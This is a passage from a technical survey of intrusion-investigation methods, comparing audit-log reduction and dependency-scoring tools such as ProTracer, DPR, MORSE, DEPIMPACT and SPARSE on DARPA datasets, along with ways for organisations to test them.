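*ProTracer*, by Ma, Zhang and Xu, avoids writing most events to the log. When an execution unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer adds a label for that input to the unit without writing to the log. When the unit writes a file, sends data or starts a process, ProTracer logs the event together with the unit's labels. This is a coarse form of taint tracking, in which labels apply to whole units and files, so ProTracer doesn't have to follow every instruction. It slowed server programs by less than 7%,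 while the standard Linux audit system slowed them more than five times as much.

In one example, a user clicks a link to a PDF. The browser downloads it to a temporary file, passes it to a PDF reader and deletes the temporary file. The user then saves the document. ProTracer handles 15 events but ends up with only two log entries, one for the browser's message to the reader and one for the saved file. The saved file's entry has a label for the message, and the message's entry has a label for the network connection, so a backward trace can still find where the document came from.

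Ma and colleagues emulated three months of use on a server and a client computer, starting from programs that BEEP had already divided into units:

| Computer | BEEP log | After LogGC | ProTracer log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 151 GB | 20 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Client | 160 GB | 9.6 GB | 2.3 GB |

These savings depend on the size of the units. In the browser example, an ordinary log needs 450 entries for 400 connections and 50 files. ProTracer would need only 50 entries, but if the whole day counted as one unit, those entries would contain 10,200 labels in total. With eight connections per unit, the number of labels would fall to 400. Hossain and colleagues object more generally that a process with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs can produce up to $nm$ labels, compared with $n + m$ entries in an ordinary log. In their experiments without units, this approach made logs substantially larger.

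ProTracer also leaves out inputs that never lead to an output. In one test, a client connected to a file server but lost its connection before anything else happened, and ProTracer's log had no record of it. The omission doesn't affect a trace from a damaged file, but it matters to an investigator who wants to know who probed the server.

### Eight techniques on the same data

Most published reduction rates come from each technique's own developers, who often used private data. Inam and colleagues therefore re-implemented eight techniques and tested them on the same four DARPA datasets, the THEIA and TRACE recordings of Engagements 3 and 5. The techniques were LogGC, NodeMerge, CPR, F-DPR, S-DPR, PCAR, LogApprox and a version of Winnower adapted to single processes.

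Of the eight techniques, S-DPR removed the most data, 87.3%. All eight together removed 90.7%, so they mostly target the same events. For example, CPR removed nothing that S-DPR didn't also remove. LogGC and NodeMerge did poorly alone but removed some of what S-DPR missed, and the three together removed 90.2%. The best combination of three techniques without either version of DPR removed only 73.8%.

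The results varied widely between programs. This table covers some of the busiest, with the percentage of each program's events that a technique removed:

| Program and dataset | Share of dataset's events | LogGC | NodeMerge | CPR | S-DPR | PCAR | LogApprox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluxbox (window manager), THEIA 3 | 24% | 1% | <1% | 1% | 99% | 2% | 92% |
| Firefox, THEIA 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 15% | 96% | 37% | 56% |
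| Firefox, TRACE 3 | 76% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Bash, THEIA 5 | 23% | <1% | 5% | 75% | 97% | 93% | 3% |
| Xvnc4 (remote desktop), TRACE 5 | 53% | 0% | <1% | 72% | >99% | >99% | <1% |

S-DPR removed 96% of Firefox's events in one recording but only 21% in another. Inam and colleagues note that the TRACE recording from Engagement 3 contains an unusually large share of process events, whereas most reduction techniques target reads and writes.

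The overall figures probably depend heavily on one program, Xvnc4, which produced more than half of the events in the TRACE recording from Engagement 5. That recording makes up 77% of the data by size. A company whose computers do different work shouldn't expect an 87% reduction. On TRACE 3, both versions of DPR removed less than 60%.

LogGC did poorly partly because the DARPA recordings leave out many of the events that mark the end of a process or the closing of a file, which it needs to recognise dead ends. Its results on Inam and colleagues' laboratory data were closer to the published ones. Michael and colleagues had measured a 38% reduction on a smaller sample of the THEIA data from Engagement 3, compared with 9% in this test.

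Inam and colleagues then combined the techniques with gzip, a standard compression program:

| Method | Size reduction | Original size divided by new size |
|---|---|---|
| All eight reduction techniques | 90.70% | 10.8 |
| Gzip only | 95.61% | 22.8 |
| All eight, then gzip | 99.46% | 185.4 |

By their estimate, a company with room for three days of raw logs could keep 32 days with reduction, 68 days with gzip, or about a year and a half with both.

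Gzip alone saves more space than all eight techniques, and it loses no information. But searching a gzipped log is slow, because an investigator has to decompress the whole file first. In a test on a small part of the data, the average backward trace took 0.58 seconds with gzip and 0.0004 seconds without it. A compression method that preserves the graph's structure took 0.006 seconds but reduced the size by a factor of only 2.8. Reduction is therefore most useful for logs that investigators need to search quickly, or on top of compression when storage is very tight.

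### Detecting attacks in a reduced log

An investigator usually needs an alert to start a trace, so a reduced log should still work with the software that raises alerts. Inam and colleagues tested this on one dataset, the THEIA recording from Engagement 3. One of the detectors they used was DeepLog, which learns the usual sequences of log events and flags unusual ones. They divided the log into one-second windows and measured DeepLog's recall, the share of windows containing attack activity that it detected.

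| Log | Reduction | Attack windows detected | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreduced | 0% | 27 of 31 | 87.1% | 24 |
| LogGC | 9.4% | 27 of 31 | 87.1% | 24 |
| NodeMerge | 10.4% | 27 of 31 | 87.1% | 24 |
| CPR | 22.0% | 25 of 31 | 80.6% | 29 |
| PCAR | 37.1% | 25 of 31 | 80.6% | 29 |
| LogApprox | 60.8% | 23 of 30 | 76.7% | 47 |
| F-DPR | 89.5% | 4 of 28 | 14.3% | 63 |
| S-DPR | 92.5% | 4 of 28 | 14.3% | 78 |

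Under both versions of DPR, DeepLog missed 24 attack windows and raised more false alarms. Three other attack windows were missing from the count, presumably because the reduction left no events in them.

DPR may have kept the links an investigator would follow even though recall fell, because DeepLog relies on the order and repetition of events, which DPR removes even when the trace stays the same. Inam and colleagues also used the settings recommended for unreduced logs, so adjusting those settings might recover some of the lost recall. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 31 attack windows on one machine.

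Still, two other detectors got worse in the same way. StreamSpot, which scores whole graphs, scored the attack graph 0.52 and the harmless graph 0.08 before reduction. With S-DPR, the scores were 0.44 and 0.25, so the two graphs became harder to tell apart. ProvDetector picks the 20 most suspicious paths in a graph, and nine of them changed under DPR. The test was easy for both detectors, because one graph contained only attack activity and the other contained none.

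A company could avoid much of this problem by running its detectors on the full event stream and reducing the log afterwards. But that doesn't help when someone reads about a new type of attack and wants to search old logs for it. Altinisik, Deniz and Sencar (2023) warn in *PROVG-SEARCHER* that reduction methods often don't preserve enough of the graph for general pattern searches, because their designers built them for tracing or for detecting unusual events.

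### The false dependencies that remain

Suppose the browser makes 20 read calls for each of its 400 connections and 100 write calls for each of its 50 files. The full log then has 13,000 entries. If the browser handles the connections and files one after another, CPR can shrink the log by more than 96%, to 450 entries, but all 10,150 false dependencies remain.

DPR doesn't remove false sources either, because it guarantees that backward traces find the same sources as before, including any that were there only because of a false dependency.

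LogGC can remove some false dependencies, but only those that lead to dead ends. If the last ten of the 50 files were temporary, removing them would eliminate 3,640 of the 10,200 possible links. A trace from any of the other 40 files would be just as ambiguous as before.

Ma and colleagues' attack tests show a similar pattern. In one case, ProTracer's graph had 128 nodes, compared with 580 in BEEP's, and the queries took 11 seconds instead of 74, but both graphs contained the same 33 sources and 23 processes. The numbers of sources and processes also matched in the other four attacks. The investigator gets an answer sooner and has less to read, but still has just as many processes to consider.

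Reduction can also interfere with the methods that do remove false dependencies. MCI and PalanTír, for example, match sequences of system calls in the audit log, and would presumably have trouble if a reduction tool had already deleted some of those calls. Dividing programs into units before reducing the log is therefore better, and it also gives LogGC and ProTracer more to remove.

Where storage allows, the safest arrangement is probably to keep a reduced log for everyday searches and a compressed copy of the full log for serious investigations. At 1 GB a day and the gzip compression rate that Inam and colleagues measured, nine months of complete logs would take about 12 GB per machine.

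## Choosing which dependencies to follow

Reducing the log leaves most false dependencies in place, and the methods that remove them need modified programs, models of each program or special recordings. An investigator who has only an ordinary audit log can instead keep the coarse graph and search part of it, using a rule to decide which links to follow. The rule estimates which links probably don't matter, but it can't establish that they are false. If an estimate is wrong, the trace can lose a real step of the attack.

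### MORSE: suspicion that fades

MORSE, a tool by Hossain and colleagues, scores how trustworthy data is. Every process, file and network address has an integrity tag, which is a number from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as suspicious. In the tests, network addresses started with low tags and existing files with high ones. A process that reads data with a lower tag than its own takes on the lower value and can pass it on to the files it writes. This is a coarse form of taint tracking, with one tag for a whole process instead of labels on each byte. (MORSE keeps a similar tag for confidentiality, which helps it notice leaks of secret data.)

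If tags could only fall, suspicion would spread through every busy program, much as it does in an ordinary forward trace. MORSE prevents this by being strict with processes that an attacker may control and lenient with the rest:

| Kind of process | When it applies | Added to the tag when the process writes | What happens to the tag over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | The process runs code from a suspicious source | Nothing | Nothing |
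| Suspicious environment | A suspicious process started it, but its own code is benign | 0.1 | Rises towards 0.45 with a half-life of 0.5 seconds |
| Benign | Neither applies | 0.2 | Rises towards 0.75 with a half-life of 0.25 seconds |

The amount in the third column is called attenuation. The argument for it is that a malicious file can only do harm through a benign program if it exploits a flaw in that program. To spread further, it must make the program write another file that exploits a flaw in the next program. Suppose a benign program reads data with a tag of 0 and immediately writes a file, which gets a tag of 0.2. A second benign program reads that file and writes one with a tag of 0.4, and a third does the same and writes one with a tag of 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so MORSE does not treat the third file as suspicious.

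The gradual rise in the last column is called decay. Hossain and colleagues expect an exploit to succeed or fail within about 50 to 200 milliseconds of the program reading it. If nothing suspicious has happened by then, the input was probably harmless. After $n$ periods, a tag that started at $v_0$ has the value

$$v_n = v_0 d^n + (1 - d^n)T,$$

where $T$ is the value the tag rises towards and $d$ is the share of the remaining gap that is left after each period. With periods of 0.25 seconds, a half-life of 0.25 seconds means that $d = 0.5$. A benign process with a tag of 0.15 therefore reaches $0.15 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.75 = 0.45$ after a quarter of a second and 0.60 after half a second. It passes the threshold after about 0.32 seconds. Only processes recover in this way, and files keep their tags.

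In the browser example, suppose the backup program writes its copies to a second disk at ten files per second, starting with the 50 downloads. Each download has a tag of 0.2, so its copy gets 0.4 and stays suspicious. Once the program moves on to the 950 older documents, its own tag recovers so quickly that all their copies count as benign. An ordinary forward trace from the first connection would include all 1,000 copies, but under these rules only the 50 copies of downloads are suspicious.

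The rules help much less with the browser itself. Every connection starts with a low tag, so any file that the browser writes soon after receiving data is suspicious. The tag doesn't record which of the 400 connections made the file suspicious.

### From alarms to a graph

MORSE also uses the tags to raise alarms, for example when a process runs a suspicious file, overwrites a trusted file while holding suspicious data, or sends confidential data to the network. From each alarm, it searches back through the chain of processes for an earlier alarm and groups the two together. An analyst can then pick the few groups with the most weight, and MORSE takes their closest common ancestor as the entry point. It marks that process as suspicious, recalculates the tags, and searches forward through everything with a tag below the threshold. The final graph also includes the immediate neighbours of whatever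 this search finds.

In the CCleaner ransomware attack, the login with a stolen password raised no alarm. The attackers then copied a program onto the machine, and it had a low tag because it came from an unknown internet address. The program raised an alarm when it ran and more alarms when it replaced the user's files. MORSE traced these alarms back to the process that had copied the program onto the machine. The resulting graph had 39 nodes, compared with about 3,100 without attenuation and decay. The graph still included the user's backup program, which had read files that the ransomware wrote, but it left out most of the backup program's other activity.

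Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on ten attacks from the third and fourth DARPA exercises.

| Graph | Nodes without attenuation and decay | Nodes with both |
|---|---|---|
| CCleaner ransomware | 3,100 | 39 |
| Dropbear, a login server with a hidden backdoor | 59,967 | 1,988 |
| All ten attacks together | 111,082 | 2,833 |

The graphs shrank by a factor of 35 (geometric mean), and the researchers report that no relevant node was missing. The exception was Dropbear, whose graph still had about 2,000 nodes, 70% of all those left. People kept using this login server for the rest of the recording, and because the server was malicious, any of its later actions could have been part of the attack. If the analyst had built the graph within ten minutes of the attack, it would have had only 20 nodes.

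Another attack needed human judgement. An intruder used a rootkit that was already on the machine when logging began, and the only sign was a single alarm, raised when a command shell sent out a password file. The graph from that shell was large, so the researchers limited it to links in which one process started or ran another.

The number of alarms fell by a factor of 11.4 on average. The recordings from the third exercise had produced 1.69 million alarms, so even a tenfold reduction leaves around 170,000, of which 126 were correct. Grouping the alarms is therefore at least as important to the analyst as reducing their number.

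More lenient settings eventually hide attacks. The tests showed almost no false negatives with an attenuation of 0.2 or less, but the number rose at higher values. At 0.25, internet data that passes through one pipe and then into a file already reaches a tag of 0.5, and some login services handle data this way. False negatives were less sensitive to decay and didn't increase much until tags recovered about four times as fast as in the standard setting. Hossain and colleagues chose the standard values by reasoning about how exploits work and then checked them on the attacks in these tests, so the safety margin might be narrower for other attacks.

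MORSE was developed from SLEUTH, an earlier tool from the same group that also used tags but had no attenuation or decay. SLEUTH could reduce false alarms by flagging only processes whose code came from an untrusted source. This restriction worked well in the first DARPA exercise, but Hossain and colleagues found that it would have missed half the attacks in the third and fourth exercises.

### Could an attacker wait for the suspicion to fade?

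An attacker who knows about decay and attenuation might try to exploit them by letting time pass or sending data through several programs. Hossain and colleagues argue that this is easy only in processes the attacker controls, and MORSE doesn't apply either rule to those. Running downloaded code, loading it as a library or injecting it into another process makes a process suspicious. MORSE treats a script as code when a command interpreter reads it. To use benign programs instead, an attacker would have to find an existing chain of them that already copies the right data.

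Processes in a suspicious environment are a middle case, since the attacker may have chosen their instructions. Their own tags never rise above 0.45, so they always stay in the graph, but some of their outputs could be left out. An analyst can prevent this by treating these processes as fully suspicious, which in the tests increased the combined size of the graphs from 2,833 to 3,593 nodes. She can also try other settings quickly, because building a graph took an average of 69 milliseconds.

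This answer is fairly strong once MORSE has identified the right processes, but weaker before then. Someone who logs in with a stolen password gets an ordinary command shell, which MORSE treats as benign until other alarms lead back to it. The researchers accept that some attacks will go undetected and expect other detectors to help.

### Following the rarest links

PrioTracker (2018) and NoDoze (2019) choose links by how unusual they are. Both need statistics on what normally happens, such as how often a given program starts a shell.

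PrioTracker prioritizes the search when time is short. It gives higher priority to unusual events and lower priority to processes with very many links, because following those links would use up the time. NoDoze ranks whole paths instead of single events. This might help when no single step of an attack stands out. For example, if three steps each occurred in one of ten ordinary cases and were independent, the whole sequence would occur in only one of 1,000.

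Fang and colleagues ran both tools on their attack with the hidden download, where an ideal result would have 12 edges. PrioTracker returned 114,614 edges. The attack went through a command shell with very many links, so the tool could only keep the attack by also keeping a lot of other activity. NoDoze returned 37,251 edges. Many of these came from `grep`, a common text-search program, which was harmless but looked rare because it had seldom run while NoDoze was collecting its statistics.

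### DEPIMPACT: estimating influence on the alert

Fang and colleagues' own tool, DEPIMPACT, compares the links within one backward trace by their timing, the amount of data they carried, and the number of links at their nodes, so it doesn't need a record of normal behaviour. If the suspicious file is 40 kilobytes long, for example, a process that received about 40 kilobytes shortly beforehand is a good candidate for its source. Fang and colleagues found that many harmless links carried similar amounts of data, so DEPIMPACT combines all three features into a single weight, using a statistical method that looks for the combination that best separates two groups.

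It then works back from the point of interest. Let $I(u)$ be the estimated impact of node $u$ on the alert, and $w(u,v)$ the weight of the link from $u$ to $v$. Then

$$I(u) = \sum_{v} w(u,v)\,I(v),$$

where the sum covers every node that $u$ leads to directly. If a process leads to two nodes with impacts of 0.8 and 0.2, and the links have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its impact is $0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.74$. The tool adjusts the weights separately at each node. Otherwise, an important link early in the attack could look insignificant merely because it was far from the alert.

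Finally, DEPIMPACT ranks the possible entry points, which are the nodes with no incoming links. It ranks files, processes and network addresses separately. It then traces forward from the top-ranked candidates and keeps only the links that also appear in the backward trace. In the attack with the hidden download, the attacker's address ranked first among about 27,000 network entry points, and the malicious script ranked second among about 7,000 files.

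Fang and colleagues report that their graphs for 15 attacks averaged 234 edges, about 4,600 times fewer than the original traces, and missed no attack edges. Each analysis finished within six minutes. Their figures for the hidden download don't quite agree. They describe a result with 12 edges but also report that PrioTracker's graph was about 141 times larger and NoDoze's about 46 times larger, and both ratios imply a result of roughly 810 edges.

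### SPARSE: scoring whole paths

SPARSE, by Ying and colleagues, combines tags with scores. As events arrive, it marks as suspicious every process that receives data from an unapproved network address. The mark passes to files the process writes, processes it starts, and anything that reads those files. Unlike MORSE's tags, these marks never fade. When an alert arrives, SPARSE already has a list of the suspicious events that led to it. On 15 attacks, this stage reduced the average trace from 227,589 edges to 417, mainly by leaving out activity with no connection to the outside.

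The second stage scores the remaining paths. For each event, SPARSE looks at the earlier events that could have caused it and measures how closely each one resembles it in time and data size. If event $e$ is one of $n$ possible causes of event $f$, its score is

$$\left(1 + \frac{n-1}{C}\right) \cdot \frac{\text{similarity of } e \text{ to } f}{\text{total similarity of all } n \text{ causes to } f}.$$

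The first factor stops the scores from shrinking too much when there are many candidates. With the standard setting of $C = 5$, two candidates with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.9 and 0.3. If all the candidates look equally likely, each one's score approaches 0.2 instead of zero as their number grows. A path's score is the average of its events' scores, and SPARSE drops any event that occurs only on paths scoring below 0.5.

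This reduced the average result to 113 edges, and SPARSE missed none of the attack edges. The second stage took 1.6 seconds on average. Ying and colleagues ran three other tools on the same attacks. Their table gives the number of unrelated edges that each tool kept and the number of attack edges that it missed. Some of the printed averages don't match the individual results, so medians are safer here:

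| Tool | Unrelated edges kept (median) | Unrelated edges kept (worst attack) | Attack edges missed, out of 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEUTH | 622 | 4,558 | 86 |
| NoDoze | 717 | 92,091 | 30 |
| DEPIMPACT | 189 | 15,774 | 11 |
| SPARSE | 47 | 453 | 0 |

DEPIMPACT does much worse in this rerun than in Fang and colleagues' own tests of the same attacks. For the hidden download, the rerun started from a smaller backward trace but returned 14,992 edges. DEPIMPACT also took almost two hours per attack on average. Ying and colleagues say that it adds unrelated activity because it picks one entry point of each kind, and a forward trace from a single wrong entry point can do that. It is unclear whether both groups used the tool in the same way, so its accuracy can't be determined from either set of figures.

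SPARSE's own results also need some caution. For the "Dataleak" attack, the table lists 47 edges after the first stage and 83 after the second, although the second stage should only remove edges. Ying and colleagues also appear to have chosen the settings by testing 81 combinations on these same attacks, so I expect somewhat worse results on other attacks.

The similarity score is also limited by the assumption that attacks run automatically, with steps that follow each other quickly and pass on similar amounts of data. Gui and colleagues describe malware that searches for passwords over days or even months and pauses to avoid attention. Compressing stolen files before sending them also changes their size. However, SPARSE kept the full path of the "Dataleak" attack, which included compression, so a single compression step does not always cause it to lose the path.

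### Do attacks look unusual?

Hossain and colleagues object to ranking by rarity because it needs statistics that represent normal activity, which are difficult to get. They couldn't get them from the DARPA recordings, because behaviour on the attack days differed significantly from behaviour in the training data. Fang and colleagues say that computers in large companies do such different things that a general record of normal behaviour is almost impossible to obtain.

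The other objection is that attackers can make their software behave like ordinary software. The ransomware in the CCleaner attack read and replaced many files, and the real CCleaner also reads and removes many files. The user's harmless backup, however, read files it had never read before, which would have looked unusual. Ranking by rarity could therefore miss the attack and highlight the backup. The argument is plausible, but Hossain and colleagues don't report testing it by running PrioTracker or NoDoze on the attack.

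MORSE avoids these assumptions but instead assumes that malicious input compromises a benign program almost immediately or not at all, and that malicious data rarely survives passing through several benign programs. It works best if the machine was clean when logging began, although it still detected several attacks that relied on malware installed earlier.

I think MORSE's assumptions are somewhat safer against a skilled attacker, who has more control over how malware behaves than over how quickly a browser processes its input. However, they concern programs being taken over, and false information can do harm without exploiting any program. If someone plants a forged invoice and three ordinary programs copy and convert it in turn, the final version could count as benign, even though its contents came from the attacker. Checking for rarity might catch this if the route was unusual.

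In Ying and colleagues' tests, SLEUTH missed 43% of the attack edges and NoDoze missed 15%. These results don't settle the dispute, because the tests left out MORSE, which was designed to fix SLEUTH's failures. They also excluded attacks that deliberately imitate normal activity, which are the attacks in dispute.

### DEPCOMM: summarising instead of deleting

An analyst may not want to delete evidence based on a score. DEPCOMM, by Xu and colleagues, keeps the whole trace but divides it into communities, which are groups of processes that work together on a task. For example, a script might start one program to pack some files, another to compress them and a third to send them. These processes have the same parent and pass data to each other, so they belong in one community, along with the files they use.

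To find the communities, DEPCOMM takes many random walks through the graph from each process, favouring routes to close relatives. It groups processes with similar walks into the same community. It then merges repetitive activity, such as a shell that opens the same text editor 13 times. Finally, it lists the paths along which information entered and left each community, ranked by how likely they are to represent the community's main activity. A path that contains the point of interest, for instance, ranks higher.

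Across 14 attacks, DEPCOMM divided the average trace of 1,302 nodes into 18.4 communities. After merging, each community had about 16 nodes and 32 edges. This reduced the total per trace from about 7,550 edges to roughly 590. An analyst usually wouldn't need to read every edge, because the two highest-ranked paths in each community were enough to investigate all 14 attacks. When Xu and colleagues combined DEPCOMM with HOLMES, a tool that looks for the typical stages of an attack, the combination identified 96.2% of the communities that contained attack activity, missing two.

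The path scores are less useful for comparing communities. For one data theft, DEPCOMM produced ten communities, three of which contained the attack. The main path in the community where the attacker installed a backdoor scored 0.57 and the main path for routine scheduled jobs scored 0.62, so an analyst who read the communities in order of score would have reached the scheduled jobs first.

### Letting the analyst write the rules

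The tools so far apply a fixed rule, but analysts often know things that the rule can't include, such as which server holds the customer data. Gui and colleagues' APTrace lets analysts write the limits of a backward trace as a short query and change it while the trace is running. One example query traces back from a write to a sensitive document to find the outside address behind it. The trace covers two computers and one month of logs, and stops after ten minutes or when the graph is 25 links across.

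The first version of this query found nothing useful in the time allowed. The analyst used the partial graph to identify two suspicious programs and added their names to the query so that APTrace would explore paths through them first. In the third version, she also excluded Windows File Explorer, and the trace reached the address. Always excluding Explorer would be unsafe, but an analyst can decide that excluding it is reasonable in a particular case.

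This way of working requires regular updates. An ordinary search that reaches a node with a huge history can go a long time without showing anything. APTrace divides the search into smaller time windows and displays links as it finds them, which made the longest 1% of waits between updates 57 times shorter. Across the real attacks that Gui and colleagues tested, analysts' rules removed more than 99.5% of the irrelevant events.

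ZEBRA, by Yang and colleagues, alternates between tracing and searching for patterns. One example involves an attacker who broke into a web server, collected password files from a second machine and sent them out through the first. An analyst could investigate the first machine with six queries:

1. Search for an archive of sensitive files that went to an unknown address.
2. Trace back from the archive to the copying program that created it.
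3. Search that trace for the program's input, which came from the second machine.
4. Trace back from the process that sent the archive out.
5. Search this second trace for the attacker's address, which leads to the web server.
6. Trace forward from the web server.

The complete graphs of the two machines had 154,353 edges, of which 20 were relevant to the attack. This example is much more favourable than the average across 28 attacks, where ZEBRA's graphs had about 18 times fewer edges than ordinary traces. Three of ZEBRA's four researchers later worked on Provexa, a system for the same kind of step-by-step investigation (Tsegai, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its query language, ProvQL, also covers pattern search and tracing, with limits that the analyst sets.

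*PROGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a query language that lets analysts write the scoring rule themselves. A query can set a weight for each link, pass scores back from the alert, and combine several traces. An analyst could therefore write a method like DEPIMPACT as a query and replace its weights with ones that suit the case. She could also trace back from two alerts and keep only what both traces share, as King and Chen's tool already allowed. Reproducing one ProGQL query in Cypher, a general graph language, took 32 separate queries.

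ProGQL fetches links from a database as it needs them instead of loading the whole log into memory. On 14 attacks, with an average of 19 million events to search, it used about 5 GB of memory, an eighth as much as DEPIMPACT, and finished within 224 seconds. Its results still included all the attack steps.

The researchers who tested ZEBRA and ProGQL wrote the queries themselves, for attacks they had staged or already understood. The tests show that the languages can express a successful investigation, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly an analyst would find the right queries for an unfamiliar attack. A badly chosen limit can also hide evidence, just as a bad score can. *SherAgent: Scaling Attack Investigation in the Wild* (July 2026, cited here as *SherAgent* (2026)) uses a large language model in a similar cycle of querying, filtering and tracing back.

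## Choosing a remedy and testing the result

An organisation's choice among these remedies depends on what it can change on its machines, which events it records, how long it keeps them, and what it needs the trace for.

A company that can modify its busiest programs can mark execution units directly. If it can change only its logging settings, it has to infer the units, and if it can change nothing, it has to work with its existing logs.

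That log may lack events that a trace needs, and there is little published guidance on what to record. For example, *When is logging sufficient* (2025) says a MITRE logging standard mentions the need for logging requirements without specifying them. It also says that most research in the area filters existing logs. Judging by the time rule for tracing, a log seems to need at least process starts and exits, individual reads and writes, and network connections, each with a timestamp and an identifier that the system never reuses.

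Logs also have to go back far enough. Hossain and colleagues describe attack campaigns that last months or years, but Michael and colleagues wrote in 2020 that organisations often purge log data within days. If the attacker arrived in March and the oldest log is from May, no remedy can recover the entry point. The backward trace may still look complete, because a file the attacker planted in March looks like any other file that existed before logging began.

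Keeping every log takes a lot of storage. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 70 petabytes of logs a year for a typical bank with 20,000 computers, or about 9.6 GB per computer per day. Compressed with gzip at the rate Inam and colleagues measured on the DARPA logs, a year of logs would still take about 3 petabytes. Michael and colleagues suggest that, if space is short, a sparse S-DPR log covering a long period may be better than a detailed log covering a short one, since analysts could still find the root cause. *FAuST* (Inam, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) identifies subsets of reduction techniques that work well together, which makes it easier to choose a combination.

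Quick triage can tolerate some gaps in the trace because it only has to establish whether an alert is real and which machine to isolate. A full account of the damage needs a complete trace, since a missing file may be a backdoor that nobody removes. Endpoint telemetry is better suited to triage. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph built from Carbon Black's telemetry. The telemetry covers processes, files and connections broadly and gives each process a stable identifier, but it lacks the later reads and writes that could rule out false dependencies.

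| What the company can change | Events available | Keeping the evidence | Quick triage | Full account of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it has only endpoint telemetry | Process starts, first accesses to files, connections | Export the telemetry if the product deletes it too soon | Follow process starts first; ignore services that pass nothing on | Trace with open-ended accesses, then inspect or restore whatever the trace reaches |
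| Nothing, but it has a full audit log | Reads, writes, process starts and exits | Compress the full log, because MCI needs the original sequence of calls | Score the links with MORSE, DEPIMPACT or SPARSE | Build MCI models for the busiest programs; treat the others as single units |
| Logging settings | Audit log, programs' own messages, Windows logons | Compress the full log; keep a reduced copy for searching | Split by message or logon session, then score the links | Use the same units, but follow every link |
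| Programs | Audit log with unit boundaries | Mark the units before reducing the log | Use BEEP or MPI on the busiest programs, then score the links | Use the same units, but follow every link |
| Recording software on selected machines | Audit log and all inputs needed for replay | Allow about 1 TB per machine for nine months | Use the coarse graph | Replay the processes whose sources are still ambiguous |

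A company can use different remedies on different machines, such as replay on the server that holds customer data and logon sessions on the workstations.

### Testing the choice

Published reduction rates come from other organisations' machines, so a company should test a remedy on its own:

1. Stage an attack during normal work. The attacker writes down every process, file and connection involved, and someone checks the list against separate evidence, such as a comparison of the machine's files with a clean backup.
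2. Trace the attack from a realistic alert without the remedy.
3. Fix the remedy's settings and repeat the trace from the same alert.
4. Count the attack nodes and unrelated nodes in each graph, and check that an unbroken path still joins the entry point to the alert.
5. Give the graphs to analysts who don't know the attack. Record how long they take and whether they find the entry point and the damage.

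The numbers below are invented. An attacker breaks in through a web server, starts a shell and replaces the `login` program, and the attack involves 12 nodes. The times assume an analyst spends five seconds on each node, whereas a real test would measure them.

| Trace | Attack nodes kept | Unrelated nodes kept | Reduction | Analyst time | Path from entry point to `login` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
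| No remedy | 12 of 12 | 39,988 | – | 56 hours | Complete |
| Remedy A | 12 of 12 | 1,988 | 95% | 2 h 47 min | Complete |
| Remedy B | 11 of 12 | 39 | 99.9% | 4 min | Broken |
| Remedy C | 12 of 12 | 188 | 99.5% | 17 min | Complete |

Remedy A removes 95% of the graph, but an analyst would still need nearly three hours to read the rest. Remedy B produces a graph she can read in four minutes, but it omits the web server process. She can see that a shell changed `login` but not how the shell started, so she may repair `login` and leave the web server open to the same attack.

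A combined score can hide this failure. Researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned nodes that belong to the attack) and recall (the share of attack nodes returned). Remedy B has an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.11 for Remedy C and 0.01 for Remedy A. A company that chose by F1 would pick the only remedy that loses the entry point. Remedy C is the better choice here, even though it leaves almost five times as many unrelated nodes as Remedy B.

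One attack isn't enough for a decision, because trace sizes vary so much. The company should repeat the test with several attacks, including some it didn't use to choose the settings, and report each result separately.

### Forensic validity

Michael and colleagues object that earlier papers on log reduction relied on anecdotes, in which researchers staged an attack and checked whether a chosen query still worked. They propose measuring how much evidence remains after reduction, which they call forensic validity. Their three measures can all be written as

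$$V = \frac{|X \cap E'|}{|X|},$$

where $E'$ is the set of events in the reduced log and $X$ is the set of original events that count as evidence. The measures differ in what they include in $X$:

- **Lossless:** every event counts. This is for an attacker who might pass information through the timing of system calls, for example, so that even a repeated event could be a clue.
- **Causality-preserving:** an event counts if it could have carried new information, according to the rule that CPR uses. This assumes that attackers communicate only through channels that the log records, such as files and connections.
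- **Attack-preserving:** an event counts if it could have carried new information and belongs only to the attack. Events that also occur in normal activity don't count.

Suppose a log has 1,000 events. Of these, 200 could have carried new information, and 20 of those 200 belong only to the attack. A reduction tool keeps 150 of the 200, including 19 of the 20, and deletes everything else. The reduced log scores 15% on the lossless measure, 75% on the causality-preserving measure and 95% on the attack-preserving measure.

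Michael and colleagues applied the measures to six real exploits that they ran on virtual machines. The table gives each technique's lowest score across the six:

| Technique | Causality-preserving | Attack-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 100% | 100% |
| LogGC | 91% | 96% |
| LogApprox | 36% | 100% |
| F-DPR and S-DPR | 6% | 7% |

DPR's poor scores don't show that an investigator would reach the wrong answer. DPR deletes an event when the remaining events lead to the same ancestors or sources, and these measures count that event as lost evidence. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that how much the lost data matters probably depends on the case, and that Hossain and colleagues could still identify an attack in a DARPA log after applying F-DPR.

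LogApprox's perfect attack-preserving score also needs some caution, because LogApprox and the measure both depend on the assumption that routine activity is unimportant. An attacker who mostly used ordinary programs and files would leave few events for the measure to count.

None of the three measures penalises false dependencies. Those that LogApprox adds do not lower its scores, and an unreduced log scores 100% on all three measures however large its traces are. Forensic validity is useful for checking that evidence survives, but a company still needs to count the unrelated nodes and measure the analyst's time.

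### Who decides what belongs to the attack?

Michael and colleagues ran their own exploits because the DARPA recordings they used contain several intrusion attempts, and DARPA documented only some of them well. Two of the researchers then marked every event on the forward trace from the entry point. They agreed on every event, but their labels would include any false dependencies in the trace.

Saito had to ask an author of an earlier paper to help identify the malicious nodes in the DARPA data. Guerra and colleagues use a published set of labels called REAPr, which counts a process as part of the attack if it appears in both a forward trace from the root causes and a backward trace from the final effects. Processes that appear only in the forward trace count as "contaminated", and Guerra and colleagues exclude them from scoring because DARPA's reports are too coarse to show what role they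 played.

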